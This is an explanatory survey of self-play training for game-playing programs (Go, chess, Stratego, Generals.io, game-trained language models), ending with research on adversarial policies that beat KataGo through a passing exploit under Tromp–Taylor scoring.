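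Current-policy self-play leads checkpoint self-play by 2.9 percentage points against Smart. With 1,000 games each, the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to +7.2. A gap of this size would reach two standard errors only with around 2,300 games each. Even then, the result would apply only to these two trained programs, because Patwa trained one program per setting and another run with different random numbers might reverse the order.

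Current-policy self-play also did better against the other two scripted players, and against all three when Patwa repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm. But these six results come from only two pairs of trained programs. If the curricula were equally good, current-policy self-play would do better in both pairs one time in four by chance.

The three settings also differed in how much training data each game produced. With current-policy self-play, the program learned from the decisions of all four players. In the other two settings, it learned only from the seats the learner controlled. Current-policy self-play could therefore get up to four times as many training examples from the same number of games, which might explain its lead.

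The weak result of training only against Smart is more surprising, because enough such training should produce the best response to Smart. Patwa suggests that a predictable opponent keeps leading to the same few kinds of positions, so the program explores too little. The gap of 5.7 points is 2.6 standard errors, but the difference in data could explain this result too.

Patwa's results don't contradict AlphaStar's. Testing against three simple scripted players can't show whether a program has forgotten how to beat a particular strategy, and a program has less to forget after a short training run. Patwa expects that varied opponents might make programs more robust over longer training.

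### Why some positions hardly ever come up

Ordinary self-play starts every game from the opening, so it reaches a later position only if the players choose all the moves that lead there. If five of those moves each have a 10% chance, the position comes up in one game out of 100,000. It can become even rarer as the program improves, because the program mostly stops playing moves it has learned are bad. It then gets little practice at answering those moves.

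Starting some games from other positions is a direct remedy. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier versions of the idea. KataGo starts some games with several random moves or from slightly altered positions from past games. Björnsson (2023) began with positions near the end of the game and gradually moved the start back towards the opening, which sped up early training. In video games, the program Go-Explore saves promising situations and returns to them to explore further. It set a record in Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored 0.

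Go-Exploit, the method proposed in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, stores positions from self-play games or from the search and starts new games from them, choosing each with equal probability. It learned faster than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. But as a program improves, it comes to play most of the stored positions well and learns little from restarting there.

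### Restarting from the program's mistakes

Tsai and colleagues therefore restart games from positions that the program misjudged. They call the size of the misjudgment "regret", and measure it after each game by

$$\mathcal R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\big(V(s_i)-z\big)^2,$$

where $V(s_i)$ is the value the search gave to the chosen move, $z$ is the result and $T$ is the end of the game. If the program loses a game ($z = -1$), a position it had valued at 0.8 adds 3.24 to the sum, while one it had valued at −0.9 adds only 0.01. A position has high regret if the program stayed wrong for most of the remaining game.

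The search also examines many positions that never occur in the game, so they have no result and their regret is unknown. Predicting it is hard because most positions have almost none. Tsai and colleagues instead trained an extra network output to rank positions by regret. It gives each position a score $\gamma_s$, and training minimises

$$-\log\sum_s \rho(s)\,e^{\mathcal R(s)}, \qquad \rho(s)=\frac{e^{\gamma_s}}{\sum_{s'}e^{\gamma_{s'}}},$$

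which rewards the network for putting most of the probability $\rho$ on the positions with the highest regret.

The program keeps a list of 100 high-regret positions. Half of its games start from the opening and half from this list. The chance of choosing a position from the list is proportional to the tenth power of its regret, so a position with a regret of 0.9 is more than three times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.8. After restarting from a position, the program averages that position's old regret with the new one, so a position it has mastered eventually drops off the list.

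Tsai and colleagues compared this method with AlphaZero and Go-Exploit on three games, using small networks and the same number of training positions for each method. The method gained the following Elo points over the other two:

| Game | Gain over AlphaZero | Gain over Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 76 | 96 |
| 10×10 Othello | 70 | 50 |
| 11×11 Hex | 84 | 122 |

The average gain over AlphaZero is 77 points, or an expected score of about 61%. The extra outputs made each round of training 25% slower with these small networks, but only about 3% slower with a larger one.

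Regret-guided training also did best against programs from outside the experiment. Go-Exploit had a lower Elo rating than AlphaZero in Go and Hex, but it did better than AlphaZero against the outside programs in both games. In Hex, Go-Exploit beat the program MoHex in 89.2% of games, while AlphaZero beat it in 83.6%. A rating based on games between related programs can therefore rank two methods in the wrong order for other opponents.

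The most useful test started with a strong 9×9 Go program that had already trained for about 1,060 GPU-hours and won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same depth. Tsai and colleagues continued its training with each of three methods for about another 100 GPU-hours. Its win rate did not clearly change with ordinary AlphaZero training (70.2%) or Go-Exploit (69.2%), but it rose to 78.2%, measured over 1,200 games, with regret-guided restarts. The goal and the network's playing outputs were the same in all three cases, so the program's training had apparently levelled off because of the positions it trained on.

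The average regret of the listed positions also fell during training, from 0.655 to 0.296 in 9×9 Go. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because positions are listed after an unusually bad result. A program can judge a position correctly and then lose because of a random move, which produces high regret although there was nothing to correct. On average, such positions would have lower regret the next time even if the program had learned nothing.

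Individual positions provide better evidence. In one, White could win only by forming a seki, a standoff in which neither player can capture the other's stones without losing their own. The program's win rate from there rose from 47% to over 90% in a few rounds of training. From another position with the same pattern, it rose from 47% to 85%, so the program had learned more than a single sequence of moves.

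This method can't find mistakes that the program's copy never exploits, because the regret for those mistakes stays low. Finding them takes a different opponent or an outside source of positions. KataGo's developers later added training games that started from positions in known attacks.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football, using a search separate from its training. The search divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, changed the players' positions, and kept the situations in which TiZero did worst compared with another program. One failure it found involved the offside rule. Samvelyan also developed a training method that chooses the opponent and the setting together, because the hardest combination may not include the opponent or the setting that is hardest on average.

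### Why hidden information requires unpredictable play

Restarting from any position is safe in Go because a position's correct value doesn't depend on how the players reached it. This isn't true when players hide information from each other. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and wins by capturing the opponent's Flag. A player learns what an opposing piece is only when it fights. Advancing a weak piece as if it were strong can be a good move, but only if the player also advances strong pieces that way often enough for the opponent to believe the bluff.

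An invented game shows why the best play has to be random. A defender hides a Flag on the left or the right, and an attacker picks a side to attack. The right is easier to defend, so the attacker's chances of winning are:

| | Attack left | Attack right |
|---|---|---|
| Flag on the left | 80% | 20% |
| Flag on the right | 20% | 40% |

A defender who always puts the Flag on the safer right side loses 40% of the time to an attacker who notices the pattern. A defender who puts it on the left a quarter of the time loses 35% of the time, whichever side the attacker picks. The attacker does best by attacking the left a quarter of the time.

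If each player learns only the best response to the other's latest choice, the Flag and the attack keep switching sides of the board, in a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

Looking ahead is also harder in Stratego than in Go, because a Stratego player can't see the whole position. The hidden pieces could be arranged in more than $10^{33}$ ways. In Texas hold'em poker, a player can hold only 1,326 different hands, few enough for earlier programs to reason about all of them.

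### DeepNash: penalising distance from a reference strategy

DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego through self-play without looking ahead. According to Google DeepMind (2022), tree search did not work for Stratego because too much information is hidden. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) puts the number of possible game states at $10^{535}$, compared with $10^{164}$ for Texas hold'em.

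Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues explained DeepNash's training in *Mastering the game of Stratego with model-free multiagent reinforcement learning* (2022). To stop the cycling, they changed the reward during training to

$$r_i' = r_i - \eta\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)} + \eta\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}.$$

Here $r_i$ is player $i$'s ordinary reward, $\pi_i$ is the player's current strategy, $\rho_i$ is a fixed reference strategy and $a_i$ is the chosen move. The subscript $-i$ marks the same quantities for the opponent. A player loses reward for choosing a move more often than the reference strategy does, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. The constant $\eta$ sets the size of this penalty.

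The penalty lets the two strategies settle, but in a slightly wrong place, because it pulls them towards the reference. DeepNash therefore repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards using the current reference.
2. Train by self-play until the strategies settle.
3. Make the settled strategies the new reference, and start again.

In the invented Flag game, suppose $\eta$ is 0.2 and both players start from a reference that picks each side half the time. After one round, the defender hides the Flag on the left 26% of the time and the attacker attacks there 51% of the time. After four rounds, the figures are 14% and 22%. Later rounds bring both closer to the correct 25%. The final goal is still to win the original game, because the penalty disappears once the strategy matches the reference.

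In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the Stratego website Gravon. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this result is weak evidence of how it compares with top players, because most of them had already left the site. Its opponents also didn't know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, where people could do so, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

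### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, which did beat a top player. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reports that *Nature* published the work in its 1 October 2026 issue. Like DeepNash, Ataraxos started from random play, with one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. It trained against its current policy or versions close to it, without a league or any averaging over past strategies.

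Ataraxos avoids cycling by damping its learning. A penalty keeps its strategy near a random one, and other limits restrict the size of each update. The penalty and the updates both start large and shrink during training, so the strategy can improve quickly at first and settle later. The program stayed weak when the researchers reduced the penalty too slowly. When they reduced it too fast, the program gained strength early, but its play became predictable, it stopped learning, and it was often easy to exploit.

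Ataraxos also skips training on moves that it estimates made little difference, which made each round about 2.5 times as fast. The program learned more per game and ended up stronger, for reasons the researchers can't yet fully explain.

In one ablation on a game of hidden information, the program improved much less when the researchers replaced its learned starting arrangements with random ones. Random arrangements are weak, and they taught the program to expect pieces where a sensible opponent would not put them. The researchers ran this test only once and with less computing power, but a run with the same reduced computing power and the learned arrangements did better.

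To look ahead, Ataraxos needs to guess the hidden pieces. A third network learns to do this from self-play games, where the true answer is available afterwards. Before each move, the program:

1. samples possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces;
2. tries each candidate move on them and plays on for 40 half-moves, using its own network for both sides;
3. averages the network's values for the positions it reaches;
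4. adjusts its move probabilities accordingly and picks a move at random from the result.

For the settings Sokota and colleagues used, the fourth step works out as

$$\pi'(a)\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{q(a)+0.02\log\pi(a)+0.002\log\rho(a)}{0.022}\right),$$

where $q(a)$ is the average value from step 3, $\pi$ is the move network's policy and $\rho$ picks a piece and then a move at random. This is almost the same formula as KLENT's, applied to a single decision during play.

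Search raised Ataraxos's rating by 123 points, from 2,095 to 2,218. It added 2,130 points for AlphaGo Zero, although chance keeps rating gaps small in Stratego. When the researchers removed the term that keeps the new policy close to the network's, Ataraxos's rating fell to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it had without search. The search assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, and without that term it relied too heavily on this assumption.

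In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The only player to have competed in every championship since 1997 calls Niemeijer the best ever. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. If the 16 decisive games had been coin tosses, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of winning at least 15 of them.

This match was a better test for weaknesses than DeepNash's games on Gravon because it took three weeks, Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win on top of his fee. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with 8 pieces per side, he played 50 games against Ataraxos without search and then 50 with search. He lost the first series 26–21 with 3 draws and the second 31–14 with 5 draws, even though he had seen the program's arrangements before. Still, a program trained on millions of games specifically to beat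 Ataraxos would be a harder test.

Sokota and colleagues put the cost of training Ataraxos at under $8,000. This covers 16 H100 GPUs for a week and 4 more for four days, at 2025 rental prices, but not the researchers' work or their earlier experiments. They estimate that DeepNash's training would cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on one developer's memory of how long it took. Ataraxos also needed far fewer games, 163 million compared with about 5.5 billion, so cheaper and faster hardware can't explain the whole difference in cost. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind told the team that DeepNash's code no longer works.

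Ataraxos's success suggests that damping can partly replace a league. Straka and Schmid's *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result for Generals.io, a game closer to StarCraft, in which players expand across a map in real time while much of it stays hidden. Straka and Schmid dropped the imitation of human games and the population of opponents that earlier programs had used, and their program still reached first place among more than 5,000 players. It beat the top two humans by 199 games to 70, according to Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*. Neither project tested its program against an otherwise identical one trained in a league, so a league might still remove weaknesses that these human opponents didn't find.

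## What the trained players know and how far it carries over

Researchers have also studied the trained programs to find out what they learned. In Go, a good place to start is with joseki, the standard sequences of corner moves that human players have worked out over generations and regard as fair to both sides.

Silver and colleagues tracked how often different joseki, or standard corner sequences, appeared in AlphaGo Zero's games during its three-day run. Five that professionals often play appeared, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. After 10 hours, the program's most frequent corner sequence was a weak one. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the corner at the point three lines from both edges. Professionals often play this sequence too, but AlphaGo Zero later switched to a previously unknown variation.

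Whole games changed in a similar way. After 3 hours of training, the program concentrated on capturing stones, as a beginner would. After 19 hours, it fought over territory and the life and death of groups, and after 70 hours it could handle several battles and a complicated ko fight in one game.

AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, so the joseki it found probably reflect something about Go itself and not just human habit. It later dropped some of them, but this is weaker evidence that they are bad. Training makes the program play its preferred moves more and more often, so a sequence can almost disappear from self-play even if it is only slightly worse than another.

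AlphaGo Zero's network ranked the professional's move first in 49.0% of positions after the three-day run and 51.3% after the 40-day run, compared with 54.3% for the network trained on human games. The AlphaGo Zero paper contradicts itself on which network better predicted the winners of professional games. According to the text, the human-trained network did better, but the table of errors shows a lower error for AlphaGo Zero (0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network).

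### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

A program's moves show what it prefers, but not what information it uses to choose them. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) tested whether the program's chess network contained concepts that human players use. Chess suits this test because programmers have turned many such concepts into formulas. Stockfish, for instance, has a formula for "mobility", which compares how freely each side's pieces can move. The researchers used the formulas from Stockfish 8 and added 116 of their own, including some for simple tactics such as forks and pins.

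AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 steps, or layers, and each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. For each concept $c$, the researchers fitted a linear probe, which estimates the concept's value in position $s$ by a weighted sum of one layer's activations:

$$\hat c(s) = \mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf z^{l}_{t}(s) + b .$$

Here $\mathbf z^l_t(s)$ stands for the activations of layer $l$ after $t$ training steps. The weights $\mathbf w$ and the constant $b$ belong to the probe, so fitting them leaves AlphaZero's network unchanged. McGrath and colleagues fitted most probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. For concepts with a numerical score, they measured success by

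$$r^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_s\big(c(s)-\hat c(s)\big)^2}{\sum_s\big(c(s)-\bar c\big)^2},$$

where $\bar c$ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

With thousands of activations to choose from, a probe might succeed even if the network had learned nothing relevant, so the researchers ran two controls. They fitted probes that used only the raw board position, and found that many concepts were easier to predict from the network's layers than from the board. They also fitted probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept, to check that a probe couldn't fit just anything.

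Many concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results. The researchers also tried to predict the network's value output from the concepts. At first the output depended mostly on material, meaning which pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important only much later. However, AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from the way human opening play developed over the history of chess.

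A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues say this and describe their results as correlations. Their probes could find only concepts that someone had already defined.

### Teaching grandmasters something new

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. Their method had five steps:

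1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves.
2. Run a search, and compare the line of play it chooses with lines it rejects.
3. Look for a direction $\mathbf v$ in the activations that separates the two, so that $\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf z^{+}_t \ge \mathbf v\cdot\mathbf z^{-}_t$ at every step $t$, where $\mathbf z^+$ comes from the chosen line and $\mathbf z^-$ from a rejected one. Prefer directions that use few activations.
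4. Train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, and check whether it then finds the full program's moves in new positions of the same kind.
5. Keep the concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games can reproduce $\mathbf v$ more accurately than activations from human games.

Step 4 eliminated 97.6% of the candidates and step 5 another 27.1% of the remainder, so fewer than 2% survived. As a control for step 4, the researchers trained the weaker version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. Step 5 is a rougher test of whether a concept is new, because human players might know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

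One surviving concept involved improving a player's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one example, AlphaZero, playing White, attacks with a bishop, lets a pawn chase it away, and retreats to a square the bishop could have reached directly. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so a few moves later AlphaZero can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Provoking a pawn this way is a familiar trick, and the researchers thought the queen sacrifice might be the new part.

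Four grandmasters then tried to learn such concepts. One was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the others between 2700 and 2800. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then attempted a new set based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per set | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
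| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's analysis and 24 of 52 after. The fourth player solved one more puzzle than before. All four studied the analysis, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the gain came from studying it. The second set may have been easier, or the players may have got better at guessing what a computer would choose. Schut and colleagues also saw the opposite problem, where players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. The results suggest that top players can learn from AlphaZero's analysis, but four players and 52 puzzles per round are too few to say how much.

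### How professional Go has changed

Go professionals have been learning from programs for years, outside controlled experiments. Competing at the top without AI training is now practically impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies of board games that link AI to better and more original moves, but also to players settling on fewer patterns. Professional openings changed fastest soon after AlphaGo appeared and then stabilised.

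Cerioli and colleagues measured "tension", or how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. KataGo estimates who will end up owning each point. The researchers then add a stone at a random empty point, run the estimate again, and repeat this many times. Two areas are linked if their estimates tend to shift together or in opposite directions. Links weaken with distance and also depend on the liberties of a group and the size of a contested area. The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which is high when many areas are strongly linked. For each period, the researchers added up the average tension over the first 200 moves.

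In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then stayed above its old level. Even at about 100 visits per move, KataGo's self-play games had slightly more tension than recent professional games.

The rise in tension seems to come from modern professionals leaving more of the board unsettled on purpose. Greater skill alone doesn't seem to explain it, because tension falls as amateurs improve and get into fewer messy fights at close quarters.

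It is harder to show that AI caused the change. The rise began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues link its start to early Monte Carlo programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs played at strong amateur level at best, so professionals had little reason to copy them, and something else may have started the trend. The peak right after 2016 is much easier to attribute to AlphaGo.

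### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. He had five hours per game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. International Business Times gives these results:

| Game | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
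| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Before the match, Shin said that nobody could currently beat AI in an even game. His win is consistent with that, because he had two extra stones. It shows that this handicap can be enough for the best human player to beat KataGo under these conditions, but three games are too few to estimate how often. A 2–1 result is statistically compatible with Shin winning anywhere from about 9% to 99% of such games.

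The scores give another rough measure of the difference in skill. International Business Times reports an estimate that the two stones were worth about 18.5 points at the start of the last game. If the same estimate holds for the second game, KataGo made up about 14 points in that game and 7 in the third. But these figures are an indirect measure, because a player who is ahead often gives up points to make the win safer. Shin also nearly won the first game, where his estimated chance of winning was above 99% until he made a mistake in one corner.

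A handicap game may also bring out less of KataGo's strength than an even one. To win from behind, KataGo needs its opponent to make mistakes, but it searches as if the opponent will reply about as well as it would. Maximising its score doesn't identify the moves a human would find hard to answer. The news report doesn't specify KataGo's hardware, and a faster machine can search much further in 20 seconds.

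The match therefore suggests that KataGo's lead over the best human is limited when measured in handicap stones. A lead in stones can't be converted into an Elo gap for even games, where KataGo is still far ahead and is "superhuman" in the usual, though disputed, sense.

### New rules, new networks

AlphaZero used the same training method for every game but a separate network for each, so its skill at one game did not carry over to another.

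In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) applied the same method to nine variants of chess. In one, players can't castle, and in another, torpedo chess, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere, not just from their starting squares. The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch for each variant, with the same settings and 1 million training steps each time, then had each trained version play itself.

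At one minute per move, White scored 50.8% in ordinary chess and 54.0% in torpedo chess, so the new pawn move appears to favour the side that moves first. Several other variants differed from ordinary chess by less than a percentage point, and with 1,000 games per variant, those differences could be due to chance. Draws became more common in every variant when the program had more time per move.

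The researchers couldn't easily measure the new players' strength because there were no established players to test them against. They relied partly on the judgment of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, and assumed that small rule changes would leave the programs similar in strength. That assumption is plausible, but the study therefore shows more about how the variants compare than about how well AlphaZero mastered each one.

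It also doesn't show whether a network trained on ordinary chess could cope with a changed rule, because every network was trained from scratch. Some of its knowledge would probably still apply, but even a small rule change can affect whether a move is good. In ordinary chess, moving a knight to the edge of the board can be a mistake if a pawn can then advance two squares and attack two knights at once. If pawns can move only one square at a time, the same knight move may be good. A person who knows chess can see this just from being told the new rule.

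### Language models that train on games

Researchers also use games to improve language models' general reasoning. SPIRAL, a method introduced in 2025, has a model play three simple text games against itself: tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SPIRAL's reported gains on reasoning tests outside the games, and notes that the small supply of games limits such methods.

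Their own method, GameSmith, uses a language model to write new games. The model can invent the rules, but fixed code assigns the results and controls which information each player sees. A second model programs the game again from its description, without seeing the first program. If the two programs ever give different results in testing, the researchers reject the game. From SPIRAL's three games, GameSmith produced 26 new ones and, by changing the rules, board size and notation, 336 variants. Each game has a fixed way to win, but the model being trained plays many games instead of one.

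The training has two stages. In the first, called distillation, a larger model plays the games against itself, and the smaller model learns to imitate the larger model's written reasoning and moves. In the second, the smaller model plays against itself and learns from wins and losses.

A learner needs to know whether a result was better than expected, since some games favour the player who moves first. With hundreds of variants, it sees each one too rarely to find this out from that variant alone. GameSmith therefore estimates the expected result as

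$$b = \frac{K\bar y+\kappa m}{K+\kappa},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of $K$ other recent results from the same game and seat, $m$ is a prediction based on similar games, and $\kappa$ sets how much the prediction counts. Suppose that $K$ and $\kappa$ are both 4, the recent average is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1. Then $b$ is 0.3, so a win counts as $1-0.3=0.7$ and a loss as $-1.3$. GameSmith also subtracts a term for how good the current position is.

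Li and colleagues tested four models on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge, logic, and keeping track of objects and positions. The three middle columns show average scores, in percent, after imitating the same larger model on different material, with the same amount of text:

| Model | Start | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's games | GameSmith's games | GameSmith plus self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
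| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the smaller model's improvement came from imitation, before any self-play. Imitation on GameSmith's games added 17.0 points, and self-play added only 2.4. Imitation on ordinary reasoning problems added 15.3 points, so the choice of games accounts for only a small part of the gain. For Mistral-Nemo, ordinary problems worked much better than games.

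Another control removed the larger model's reasoning and kept only its moves. All four models then scored well below their starting scores, and the first fell from 45.5 to 28.8. They had probably learned to answer without reasoning first. The gains on other tasks came from the larger model's written reasoning about the games.

The gains from self-play itself ranged from 0.3 to 2.8 points and depended on the formula for expected results. With SPIRAL's formula, which keeps a separate running average for each variant and seat, two of the four models got slightly worse on GameSmith's games. In those runs scores peaked early and then fell, and Li and colleagues appear to report the best saved version of each model. Picking the best of several noisy scores can produce a small gain by itself, so the smallest improvements may not be real. The main comparisons also lack a model trained against a fixed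 opponent, which would show whether self-play mattered or whether any training on wins and losses would be enough.

Training on a greater variety of games seemed to help. When Li and colleagues raised the number of game families from 4 to 23 while keeping the amount of training material the same, the first model's average rose from 59.1 to 63.5. However, the experiment covered only the imitation stage, where the model learns from a stronger model's examples, so it doesn't show whether varied self-play helps.

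The new games helped the first model most in mathematics, where it scored 6.1 points higher than with SPIRAL's games, but it did slightly worse in logic. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new games require arithmetic to work out the score. Some skill therefore seems to carry over from these games to other tasks, which nobody has shown for AlphaZero. But the language models had learned from large amounts of text before they saw the games, while AlphaZero started with random weights.

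## Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

Most opponents in the experiments so far were trying to play well in general. An adversarial policy, or adversary, is a player trained to beat one particular program, called the victim. The victim stays frozen while the adversary trains, so its replies are a fixed part of the environment, like the rules, and the adversary only has to learn what works against them.

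### A robot that wins lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated robots. Most of their victims controlled human-like bodies, and all had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A blocker trained by self-play succeeded in 47% of games. The researchers then trained an adversarial blocker against the frozen runner for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's own training, and it succeeded in 86%.

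The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner, whose network takes the positions of the blocker's joints as input, responded with bad movements of its own. To confirm this, the researchers "masked" the runner by replacing that input with a typical starting position. The runner's win rates were:

| Runner | Against the ordinary blocker | Against the adversarial blocker |
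|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53% | 14% |
| Masked | 22% | 99% |

The runner that sees its opponent does better than the one that doesn't against an ordinary blocker but far worse against the adversarial one, so which runner is better depends on the blocker. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the adversarial blocker's wins.

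The attack worked better in some cases than in others. In a sumo game, where lying down means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim usually fell over while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. Further training protected a victim from one adversary, but the same method then produced another.

These robots were not superhuman, and an opponent could disturb them through many continuously varying inputs. In Go, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and the program also looks ahead before it moves.

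### A learned best response

Computing an exact best response is infeasible in Go, so *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed training an approximate one. The method is close to AlphaZero's, except that the opponent is fixed and the search takes the opponent's moves from that opponent's policy.

They first tested the method on games small enough to calculate a perfect best response. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, the learned best response won 93% as much as a perfect one would against one trained program. A match against a stronger player can miss much of a program's weakness. Such a player won 0.72 chips per game from this program, while the learned best response won about 2.2.

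Timbers and colleagues then attacked a replica of AlphaZero that DeepMind had trained. Wang and colleagues cite Go results from a later version of that work, in which the attacker won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move.

It is unclear whether that victim was superhuman. It never played a human, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of other programs. Depending on the chain, the estimates ranged from about 300th in the world to slightly better than Lee Sedol. DeepMind also owns the replica and keeps it private, so outsiders can't test it. Wang and colleagues, whose team included Gleave and three others from the robot study, instead chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

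### Training against a frozen KataGo

The team's main target was the strongest reliably rated KataGo network at the time. It had 40 residual blocks and had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days to train on V100s, about 30 times as many as Wu's 2019 version. The attackers let themselves feed the network any position and read its outputs, as anyone who can run a copy of the program can, but not look at its weights.

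KataGo is complex and nobody can compute perfect play, so it must have some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could find one with little computation. An attacker could win just by training a better Go player for longer, so they also tracked how much computation they used and checked whether their adversary could beat other opponents.

The adversary played every training game against a KataGo network instead of a copy of itself. It learned only from positions where it was the player to move, so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo.

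The search also had to change, because AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as AlphaZero would, which is wrong when the opponent is a different program. In the search tree, the adversary chose its own moves by the usual rule and sampled KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy output. It averaged values only from finished games and positions where it was the adversary's turn.

Modeling KataGo without search predicts its play well when it doesn't search but underestimates it when it does. A more accurate variant runs KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's turns. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, that takes about 2.5 million evaluations per move, so the team trained with the version that needs less computation.

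The adversary started from random weights, and a random player loses every game to KataGo, so the results alone would have taught it nothing. Two things got it started. It used KataGo's extra training targets, such as who owns each point at the end, which provide information even in a lost game. The team also supplied a curriculum of ever stronger victims:

1. Start with an early, weak KataGo network that doesn't search.
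2. When the adversary wins more than half its games, switch to a later network.
3. After reaching the latest network, raise its search budget step by step, eventually to 131,072 visits per move. For most of these steps, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

The adversary's own network had only 6 blocks, and each evaluation took about one-fiftieth of the computation that the 40-block network needed.

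### The passing attack

The first adversary trained only against networks without search. It won 99.9% of 1,048 games against the latest KataGo network without search, which plays at roughly the level of a weak professional. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary won by fencing off one corner, letting KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattering a few stones in KataGo's area. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, an empty area that touches both colours belongs to nobody, so the stray stones cancelled much of KataGo's territory, while the adversary's corner counted in full. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it was one pass away from losing by 86.

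The obvious objection is that KataGo played correctly by human standards and lost only because of the scoring rules. Human players would have removed the stray stones as dead, and KataGo would have won.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Its training varied the rules from game to game and gave them to the network as input. The version of Tromp–Taylor used in these matches was at least as common in training as any other rule set. The optional settings that make KataGo pass more like a human were off. The reply is sound with respect to the win condition, since KataGo's objective was to win under the stated rules and it failed to do so.

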